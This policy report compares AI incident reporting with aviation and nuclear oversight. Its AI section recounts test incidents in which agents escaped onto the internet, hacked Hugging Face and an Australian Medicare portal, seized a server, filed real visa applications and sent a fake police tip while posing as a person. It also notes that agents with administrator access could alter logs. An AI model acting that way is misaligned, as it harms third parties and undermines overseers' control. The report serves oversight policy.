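Protection made people more willing to report, and many hazards would have been much harder to find without it. But it couldn't ensure that anyone understood the reports or could order a change. It also mainly helped individuals who feared for their licences, while safe harbour proposals for AI are largely meant to reassure companies. Aviation reporting worked best under these conditions:

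- **A neutral recipient.** NASA can't punish the people who report to it, and the FAA accepts that it will not learn their names.
- **Clear terms.** A pilot can find out in advance which mistakes qualify and how long she has to report them, and she receives dated proof that she did.
- **Independent data.** Radar and flight recorders reveal events that people missed or preferred not to mention.
- **Decision-makers at the table.** CAST includes the manufacturers, airlines and officials who have to carry out a fix. The Washington controllers had to persuade managers who were not in their group.
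- **A regulator that can compel.** Many airlines installed terrain warnings voluntarily, but the FAA's rule also bound the rest.
- **An independent accident investigator.** The NTSB does not certify aircraft, run airlines or direct traffic, so it could blame the FAA and the Army for the collision without condemning its own work.

The NTSB also publishes its evidence and keeps a public record of how agencies respond to each recommendation. This makes it harder for agencies to forget an embarrassing finding, but the board can't make them act. It had long urged the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. The FAA declined to add such requirements in November 2024, in its reply to a recommendation about smaller passenger operators. The board later simulated the Washington collision with that equipment on the airliner and found that the crew would have received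 their first warning 59 seconds before impact, instead of about 20.

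## Do AI developers tell governments about failures early and fully?

Protected reporting can only help with failures that someone has noticed. An AI developer running millions of tests may not know for weeks that its model broke into someone else's computer during one of them. Four cases from 2026 have enough published dates for us to distinguish slow detection from slow reporting.

### Four failures and their dates

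In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents searched online for the answers and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's technical report. In June another of the company's agents was researching medical spending when it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

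Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), and the department processed none of them. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks and performing them on random webpages (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and sent a false tip. The model posed as someone who might know about the case, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

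| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Developer told those affected | Public learned of it | Reporting law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | Below California's threshold, officials said; OpenAI notified EU authorities |
| Medicare portal breach (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September, from the Australian government | No dedicated AI law in Australia; probably below California's threshold |
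| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October | No federal AI law; probably below California's threshold |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October | No federal AI law; probably below California's threshold |

In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email to the Australian agency. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and at least 29 more to report it. A legal deadline would have shortened only the wait after detection. Counted from 12 August, California's 15-day deadline would have brought the email forward by two weeks, and New York's 72-hour deadline by about 26 days.

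The police tip is a clearer case of slow detection. Anthropic took about ten weeks to find it, then probably a week or two to tell the police, who complained of a two-month delay. A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference. Requiring searches of test records at set intervals might have helped much more. If Anthropic had noticed the visa application in May, it could have prevented the 19 in August.

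OpenAI told Hugging Face a day after its own alert, which seems quick, but it had seen earlier signs of trouble. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent getting onto the internet without permission and using a message board that agents had improvised. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a software server. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

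Hugging Face's own automated monitoring caught the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company went to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had not yet realised that its own agents were the intruders when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

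In the other three cases, the developers told organisations that apparently hadn't noticed the failures. This is evidence of candour, since OpenAI and Anthropic could have kept quiet with a fair chance of not being found out. But they were under unusual scrutiny after July, so they may have been more open than they would be in a calmer year.

The Australian government caused some of the delay. OpenAI emailed its Medicare warning at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency looked at it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He was right about OpenAI, but a standing group with a named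 contact on each side could also have saved most of those nine days.

### How complete the accounts were

OpenAI's early account of the Hugging Face breach was much less detailed than Hugging Face's own, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. By late August, OpenAI had published a long technical report, and its staff had disclosed at a security conference that the activity began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

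The technical report is quite candid and includes the on-call staff's advice to let the test continue. But it focuses on technical lessons and leaves the company's handling of such warnings to a separate review. Officials would want to know why the leaders responsible for incidents did not hear from people who had seen agents escape in May. OpenAI also arranged for METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own findings.

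The Medicare email accurately described what the agent had read, but called it a "security vulnerability". An official skimming the inbox could easily have taken the email for a routine tip about a software flaw, though it also disclosed a break-in. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also be affected. The Australian government made the breach public (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*), and the emails show that officials had worried OpenAI would announce it first.

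Anthropic's accounts also became fuller over time. On 30 July it disclosed that models had got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the tests connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so their behaviour looked like an honest mistake. In September Anthropic reported an experiment that weakened this explanation. Staff edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. An official who had seen only the July disclosure would have known about the connection error but not that the model would attack despite clearer signs that the target was real.

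Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the 9 October report on its models' misuse of real websites, omits the names of the organisations involved. Anthropic said that some had asked for this and that details could expose weaknesses in their systems. It had briefed the White House and notified each agency, and it judged the real-world impact minimal. The reasons for secrecy are good, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on the company's own judgement of how serious the cases were.

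### How little the law required

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The state's definition of an incident depends heavily on physical harm, so the other three cases probably didn't meet it either. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force.

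OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, although lawyers disagree about whether developers' duties under EU law cover models still being tested. GovAI points out that EU law does not require an independent investigation of such an incident or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

US rules on reporting cyberattacks do little to fill the gap. Congress has passed a law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure, but important details were still uncertain in late September (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). The law also requires the organisation that was attacked to make the report. A hospital that never noticed an AI agent in its network would have nothing to report, and the agent's developer would have no duty under the law to tell anyone.

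### The federal guidance on control incidents

On 16 October the US testing centre at NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduces two definitions:

- A **control incident** occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep people in charge. The limits can be implicit, and the incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.
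- A **control near miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

A cyberattack targets a computer system or its data, while a control incident is one in which the AI system is the source of the trouble. The Hugging Face breach was both, because OpenAI's agents exceeded their limits and compromised another company's computers. The visa applications were only a control incident, because the model used a public form. If a criminal hides instructions in a webpage and an agent obeys them, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, so they are not the main cause of a control incident.

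These definitions would have covered the Hugging Face case much earlier than California's law did. On 8 May an OpenAI agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the software server, which was probably a near miss. The unauthorised access that staff saw around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, looks like a control incident. A company that followed the guidance could have warned officials then.

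The word "significant" gives companies a lot of discretion, and the agencies have left a scale for scoring severity to future work. In the Philadelphia case, staff had told the model to perform tasks on random webpages, so a company might argue that the model only did as instructed, though the reference to implicit limits probably defeats that argument. NSA's (2026) announcement of the guidance described control incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer that relied on this summary might not report an escape that harmed nobody, which the full definition includes.

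*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) suggests another way to define an incident. Before releasing a model, its developer would write down why the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to tell the government. This avoids arguments about how much harm makes an event reportable, but it requires the written case only before public release. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

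The guidance ends with three practices on reporting:

1. **Coordinate with affected parties.** This applies to organisations such as Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police, which need to know what happened so they can limit the damage.
2. **Notify government.** Hoefer reports that the guidance sets up channels for telling the three agencies about both incidents and near misses.
3. **Share information publicly.** Other developers and outside researchers can then check whether the same failure could happen elsewhere.

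These practices depend on good records, so the guidance also recommends that developers preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, and work out the root cause. It recommends a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the developer, though this would help only victims that suspect which company's agent is in their systems.

All of this is voluntary, and Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* that it leaves victims "dangerously exposed". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published after a meeting of more than 400 people, lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among the areas for future work.

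NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the same meeting, distinguishes formal notice to a designated authority from continuing exchange of information among companies, researchers and governments. The October practices mostly concern formal notice. A standing group would also need the continuing exchange, so that Google, for example, could learn in June how OpenAI's agents had escaped in May.

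### Should a candid report reduce the penalty?

Hoefer observes that the more candid a report is, the more it can help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Anyone suing OpenAI over Hugging Face could quote OpenAI's technical report on the decision to let the test continue.

The Super Intelligence Force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm. If prosecutors can read every report, companies will probably have their lawyers edit the reports before submitting them.

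The usual remedy is a safe harbour, which protects companies that report their own failures, and GovAI recommends trying one out. The objection is that it excuses harm. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and repair its systems, and it would be unfair if OpenAI's prompt report left Hugging Face to pay for that work. A company might also take more risks if it knew that reporting a failure would limit the consequences.

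The strength of this objection depends on what the government promises. It could lower its own fines for failures that companies report promptly, as aviation does for pilots' accidental mistakes. It could bar courts from using the report itself as evidence, while letting plaintiffs prove the same facts from other records. Or it could shield the company from its victims' claims, which would be much harder to justify. Lowering fines is the easiest promise to defend but may be the least effective, because state fines are so small that relief from them means little to a large developer. Lawsuits are probably a bigger worry.

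Suppose a company cares only about penalties. Let R be the penalty for a failure it reports, H the penalty for one it hides, and q the chance that outsiders discover a hidden failure. The company will report if

R < q × H

If outsiders would discover one hidden failure in five, a company is better off reporting a failure only if the penalty after a report is less than a fifth of the penalty for being caught hiding it. A safe harbour lowers the penalty after a report. The government could instead fine concealment heavily, or make discovery more likely by having outsiders check the company's records. Neither of these excuses anyone, so critics of safe harbours should find them easier to accept.

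The best argument for legal protection is probably that it would encourage companies to search for failures, rather than just report them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back over what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs. If every failure found this way leads to a lawsuit, a cautious company may decide not to search. A safe harbour limited to failures that a company finds in its own old records would reduce that fear. It should exclude failures that staff already knew about, or companies could use a later search to hide that they had failed to report them earlier.

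### What GovAI would change

GovAI published its brief on 18 September 2026, before Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip. Its seven recommendations fit the later cases well:

1. **Include near misses.** Officials could have learned in May that OpenAI's agents were trying to get onto the internet.
2. **Include training, testing and internal use.** All four failures happened there, so a law limited to released products would have missed every one.
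3. **Require independent investigations of serious cases.** OpenAI chose its own outside reviewers for the Hugging Face breach. An independent investigator could also have examined the staff decisions that OpenAI left to its separate review.
4. **Make agents easier to trace.** Hugging Face spent at least four days not knowing whose agents had attacked it, and the Philadelphia police received a tip that appeared to come from a person.
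5. **Specify what data developers must keep.** OpenAI could find the Medicare breach weeks later only because it still had the records. A company that deleted its logs after a month would have had nothing to search.
6. **Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports.** These might shorten the wait between detection and notice, which was at least 29 days in the Medicare case. They would do less about the 54 days before it.
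7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons.** OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July after a repair that held for about a day. An outside check might have found that agents could still get out through the same server.

The recommendation on testing and internal use seems the most urgent, because without it the others would not cover these cases. Near misses will be harder to write into law. Agents run into restrictions constantly, and a rule that counted every blocked attempt could send officials too many trivial reports. The federal definition helps by requiring a foreseeable or imminent risk, but someone would still have to decide which attempts qualify.

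### Measuring what companies leave out

The disclosed cases are a selected sample. The public hears about a failure only if someone detects it and then discloses it, so

disclosed cases = failures × share detected × share of those disclosed

If one developer has 40 failures, detects half and discloses everything it finds, the public hears of 20. If another has 200, detects a tenth and discloses half of those, the public hears of 10. The second developer looks twice as safe, although it has five times as many failures. The four cases above come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and xAI may have had fewer failures of this kind, or they may have searched less or disclosed less.

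Anthropic's searches show how much the count depends on the method. It first reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. It later scanned 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents in which models reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is about one in 120 million, which is nearly meaningless as a failure rate because many of the transcripts may have given the model no opportunity to cause harm. All four incidents came from cybersecurity tests built by one partner, so the count doesn't include the visa applications or the police tip.

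Outsiders could settle much of the question by searching a developer's logs themselves and comparing the results with its reports. Suppose the company has found 20 incidents in a year's records. Auditors search the same records with their own tools and find 15, of which 10 are also on the company's list. The auditors have found three-quarters as many incidents as the company, but they have also found half of the company's 20. If that half is typical of their success with all incidents, the 15 they found are half the total, which is therefore about 30. The general formula, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, is

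total ≈ (company's finds × auditors' finds) ÷ finds in common

The company would then have detected about two-thirds of its incidents. Officials would measure its candour separately by checking how many of the 20 it had reported to them, how soon, and whether the reports matched the logs.

The estimate is too low if both searches miss the same things, as they might if auditors used the company's software. It also depends on the logs being complete. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of its systems, and an agent with that access might be able to alter the logs of its actions.

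A small random sample of logs won't be enough, because serious incidents are rare. If four occur in 481 million transcripts, a sample of one million has less than a 1% chance of containing any. Auditors would have to search the full records of the riskiest tests, such as those that give agents hacking tools or a route to the internet. That would require access close to what METR had at Anthropic, including at companies less willing to grant it.

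Staging a failure would be a cheaper check. The October guidance already recommends drills that include reporting. An auditor could have a scripted agent submit a form to a dummy government website, without warning the staff who monitor the tests, and time how long a report of the incident takes to reach officials.

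## Can overseers work closely with an industry and stay independent? Nuclear power

An inspector who spends years at one company learns how it really works. She may also make friends there, or get so used to its habits that she stops questioning them. Even without a bribe, an overseer can be captured by gradually coming to see every problem the way the company does.

For more than 40 years, US nuclear power has had two standing oversight systems that risk losing their independence by working closely with the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, keeps its own inspectors at every plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) belongs to the industry, which founded it after a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. INPO sends teams that include engineers from other companies to grade each plant.

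### Inspectors who live near the plant

The government tried out resident inspectors from 1974 to 1976 and assigned twenty of them to plants in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The Three Mile Island accident sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors. The NRC now employs about 150, with at least two at each plant. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check whether managers have fixed the problems listed in the plant's own records. Employees can take safety concerns directly to the inspectors.

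Resident inspectors usually live in the same towns as the people they inspect. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees, and they must tell their managers about any existing relationships. The NRC also limits how long they can stay at one plant. The limit was five years until 1997, when NRC (1997) reported that inspectors were less experienced than before and leaving faster. The agency then raised the limit to seven years, and in September 2025 it raised it to ten.

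The latest change was also about staffing. Hanson (2025) wrote in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that forcing inspectors to move every seven years made the posts hard to fill. The agency's staff argued that other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity. But in its order, *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), the commission asked for a later study of how the change affects recruitment and retention, not of whether it makes inspectors more lenient. The NRC could check for leniency fairly easily by having visiting inspectors repeat some of the residents' work and comparing what residents miss in their second year and their ninth.

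The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, had already found that the rules contradicted each other. One manual set a firm seven-year limit, while 2024 guidance allowed exceptions, some for efficiency. NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) warned that this could create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The NRC resolved the contradiction by dropping the firm limit.

### How the NRC rates plants

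The Reactor Oversight Process began in April 2000. It replaced a rating scheme that critics considered inconsistent and highly subjective, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). The process combines inspectors' findings with performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. These cover seven areas, from preventing accidents to guarding against sabotage. Officials give each finding and indicator a colour: green for very low safety significance, then white, yellow and red as significance rises. Plants with worse colours get more inspections. Even a plant with only green ratings has had about 2,000 hours of baseline inspection a year.

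The colours make favouritism harder, because a friendly plant manager can't persuade an inspector to change a count of shutdowns. But inspectors still have to judge whether a small problem is "more than minor" and belongs in the public record. NRC regions differed widely in how many green findings they recorded. The gap peaked in 2013 and narrowed only after the agency retrained its inspectors.

In March 2026 the commission approved changes that will cut baseline inspection hours by an estimated 38%. NRC (2026) said that every plant would keep at least two resident inspectors and that fewer problems of very low significance would become formal findings. The commissioners also approved smaller, less frequent team inspections of how well plants find and correct their own problems, as the agency's focus moves "from oversight to licensing", in the order's words.

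Security inspections will shrink too, from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). By 2028 the plants will run their own mock attacks while the NRC observes. This partly resembles the delegation that let Boeing's employees check the 737 MAX, although government staff will be watching the mock attacks.

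The NRC justifies the cuts by citing the industry's improved record. A spokesman told KQ2 that the agency could adjust the hours later if performance changed. But inspections help to produce that record. Inspectors recorded the fewest findings in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted their visits, and the number rose again once they returned. King's staff recognised this and relied mainly on measures that depend less on inspectors' judgement.

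Pressure from outside the agency also contributed to the cuts. Congress had told the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on reactors. He dismissed Hanson from the commission the following month. Rules about inspectors' friendships do not protect against this kind of pressure.

### How INPO obtains compliance

INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). It can't fine a company or revoke its licence, yet the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview with Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

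An INPO team compares a plant with the industry's best practice instead of the legal minimum. Its members watch crews at work and question managers, and they are hard to fool because some of them run similar plants. INPO then grades the plant numerically and presents its criticisms to the company's chief executive in private, without releasing the report to the public.

INPO has traditionally shown the other chief executives every plant's grade at a closed annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face people whose businesses he is endangering. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's effectiveness to this involvement of top executives rather than to fines or public embarrassment. The chairman of American Electric Power said he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors, but knew less about some of its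 other generating units.

If a company still doesn't improve, INPO can escalate its complaint to the board of directors, and pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown or a change of executives, according to a presentation at CSIS. INPO's ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance, and insurers consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor. James Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, lists insurance rates alongside tough language, numerical grades and pressure from the industry as reasons the system works.

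The NRC backs all this with its power to close a plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company's directors that management was still failing, and the top two executives left in 1988. INPO's pressure may have removed them, but it worked only after the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money.

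The NRC also relies on INPO. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the NRC has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. This avoids duplicated work, but a weakness in INPO's training reviews could also weaken the NRC's oversight.

### Hostages of each other

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on well over one hundred interviews, gives the best-known explanation of why companies put up with this. After Three Mile Island, every utility could see that an accident at the worst plant might lead the public to reject nuclear power altogether, so careful companies had a strong interest in how safely careless ones ran their plants. Rees calls this "communitarian regulation", in which members of an industry develop shared standards and hold one another to them, and he argues that it can be remarkably effective.

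Interviews are good evidence of how executives experienced the pressure, but they can't show how much safer it made the reactors. The argument also depends on conditions that were unusual even in 1994. Most utilities had local monopolies, so a company lost few customers by sharing its best methods. They also ran similar reactors and could all picture the accident they feared. Even so, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

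Newer companies seem less convinced that they share a common fate. Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Several others said they might join, and one, Aalo Atomics, thought it was too early to commit. They had not experienced INPO's benefits and were trying to make money quickly. AI developers planning their own safety body resemble these start-ups in some ways, since they compete directly and have no regulator equivalent to the NRC.

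### Reactors became safer, for several reasons

King's figures cover the first 25 years of the Reactor Oversight Process. A precursor event is a failure, or a combination of failures, that could have been a step towards reactor damage.

| Measure | Periods compared | Change in yearly number |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor events | Trend from 2000 to 2024 | Down about 60% |
| Rapid shutdowns of a reactor | First five years and the years since 2020 | Down about half |
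| Inspection findings worse than green | 2000–2014 and the years since 2015 | Down about 70% |
| Performance indicators worse than green | 2000–2014 and 2015–2024 | Down 86% |

Reactor closures explain little of this improvement, because the number of reactors fell by much less than the number of problems. Part of the drop in findings came from new thresholds for security problems, and shutdowns rose slightly in the last years of the period. But the improvement is large, and it appears in measures that a lenient inspector could not easily influence.

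It is much harder to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. These figures begin two decades after its founding, and every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, so there are no American non-members to compare with members. King attributes the improvement to modified plants, better maintenance, extra safety equipment and fewer parts whose failure alone could cause trouble. INPO may have encouraged all of these changes, but the NRC may have too, and owners may have made them to avoid shutdowns. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple shutdown costs about $10 million.

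Camacho also describes a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effect on the country's reactors. In the model, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, which shows how it could improve both safety and profit. But the result depends on assumptions about how plants respond, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of real plants.

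*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a working paper, attributes more of the improvement in safety to politics. From 1954, the industry had friendly regulation and strong support in Congress. One agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split its functions and created the NRC. The paper finds evidence that ending this arrangement made American plants safer. The change overlapped with the response to Three Mile Island, so their effects are hard to separate completely.

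Around 2000, as states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities also sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. The economist Catherine Hausman compared reactors that were sold with those that weren't. She found in 2014 that safety had not deteriorated after the sales and had improved on some measures, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect it to increase output. Experience probably improved safety too, since operators spent these decades running mostly the same reactors.

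INPO probably contributed to the industry's record, because it spread good methods among companies that had previously learned from their own mistakes. But no study separates its effect from everything else that happened after 1979, and citing the record as proof that self-regulation works gives INPO credit for the NRC's work as well.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin lining that was not meant to contain the pressure and had started to bulge. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) cites a preliminary NRC estimate that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

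The cooling water in this kind of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Tubes passing through the lid had cracked, and the leaking water left acid behind. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, but its effects had not:

- Unexplained leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. It stayed well above its old level after the company repaired a faulty valve, but below the NRC's limit of 1.
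- Staff cleaned acid from the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before 1998 they had seldom needed to.
- Acid clogged the filters on radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the filters also contained rust.
- A company official said that in 2000 he showed a resident inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid itself.

The inspector didn't remember the photographs, but told GAO that he wouldn't have considered them significant. This was because he didn't know what rust and acid on the lid might mean and assumed the company would clean it before restarting the reactor, not because he was protecting the company. A regional inspector who oversaw the work that year had not seen the NRC's own warnings about acid corrosion. The region was also short of staff and busy with plants that seemed worse.

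The NRC's trust in the owner, FirstEnergy, made the problem harder to see. It rated the company a "good performer" throughout, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions. Earlier inspection reports had mentioned the leakage, acid and rust, but GAO found no discussion of them in reports written under the new Reactor Oversight Process, which left out minor problems. That is a good reason to worry about the 2026 decision to record fewer minor findings, because several small problems can have one serious cause.

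The agency's headquarters had a later chance to act. In August 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up at another plant, the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. GAO found that the agency's risk estimate was flawed and too low, yet still above the level of risk the agency generally accepted.

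This decision looks more like capture than anything the resident inspectors did. In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made it largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, although the NRC's chairman disagreed. The company had also misled the agency, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over its employees' false statements about the reactor's condition.

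The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. The industry and the agency had considered such corrosion as early as 1993 and decided that someone would notice a leak in time. The NRC accepted the industry's view without checking several of its main assumptions. Some NRC staff knew of tests in which leaking acid had corroded steel at about four inches a year, but the result was not widely known within the agency.

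INPO's reviews didn't prevent the damage either. INPO sent its members a useful warning, but only after workers had found the hole. In a blunt report that someone leaked to the New York Times, it blamed the company for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might be doing the same, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

The two overseers may also have shared too many assumptions to check each other effectively. In 1994, when the campaign group Public Citizen compared the overseers' earlier reviews of Davis-Besse and other plants, the NRC replied that its overall assessment of Davis-Besse was in "substantial agreement" with INPO's. This agreement is reassuring only if each overseer would have noticed problems that the other missed.

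### Fukushima and a regulator inside the wrong ministry

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut power to its cooling systems, causing three reactors to melt down. The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. In July 2012 the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant.

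The commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its power. The regulators didn't make the company act. In the 1990s they had asked the industry to help explain why Japan did not need to prepare for a long power cut. The main regulator depended heavily on the companies for expertise and was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. An official who insisted on expensive protection would have been working against the ministry's policy.

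The inquiry shows that regulators repeatedly helped the company avoid new requirements. It doesn't prove that an independent regulator would have required a higher sea wall in time, since experts disagreed about how large a tsunami to expect. In 2012, Japan replaced the regulator with an agency outside the economy ministry.

Regulators can make similar decisions without such close ties. After Three Mile Island, European regulators began requiring heavy filters on the vents that release gas from an overheating reactor building, but American and Japanese regulators did not, according to Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation*. At Fukushima, unfiltered gas contaminated land that about 100,000 people had to leave for years. NRC staff later recommended filters for some American reactors, at $15 million to $20 million each. The industry considered the filters too expensive,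 and the commissioners decided not to require them. The commissioners may have judged the benefit too small, but outsiders would find it hard to tell that judgement from capture.

### Cameras, seals and accounts

International nuclear inspectors rely less on trust, because a government may be cheating. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds at each site, and inspectors compare its accounts with what they count and measure. Between visits, cameras record the material, and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened a container. If the recordings are complete and the seals unbroken, inspectors know the stock is still there without measuring it all again. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". If it is lost, a later visit can't restore it, because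 material or equipment may have moved while nobody was watching. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. The IAEA later said it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could not re-establish it. Continuous monitoring couldn't make Iran cooperate, but other governments learned at once that the cameras were gone.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

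The evidence is strongest for separating the regulator from the people who promote the industry. The Japanese inquiry described what happened without that separation, and *Uranium Triangle* suggests that American plants became safer after Congress introduced it. The evidence comes from only two countries, where much else was changing, but in both it supports separation.

Investigators independent of the regulator's management also have a good record. GAO, the NRC's inspector general and the Japanese parliament all exposed failures that the regulators had played down or missed. They did so after the damage was done, so their record is better evidence that they can diagnose a failing regulator than that they can prevent a disaster. An outside body that examined a few ordinary decisions every year might catch such failures earlier.

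Objective measurements protect against favouritism only if the right limit has been chosen. The leak rate measured at Davis-Besse was accurate, but inspectors ignored it because it was below the limit of 1 gallon a minute. They might have done better to ask why it was several times higher than before. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, would not dismiss a broken seal because the amount of missing material seemed small.

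The case for rotating inspectors rests mostly on common sense. Since 1997, the NRC has doubled the time an inspector may stay at one plant, to keep its posts filled. Davis-Besse is weak evidence for shorter stays, because its resident inspectors' problem was knowing too little about corrosion, rather than being too friendly with the staff. Moving an inspector sooner would have replaced him with someone who knew the plant less well. Training and direct access to specialists would probably have helped more.

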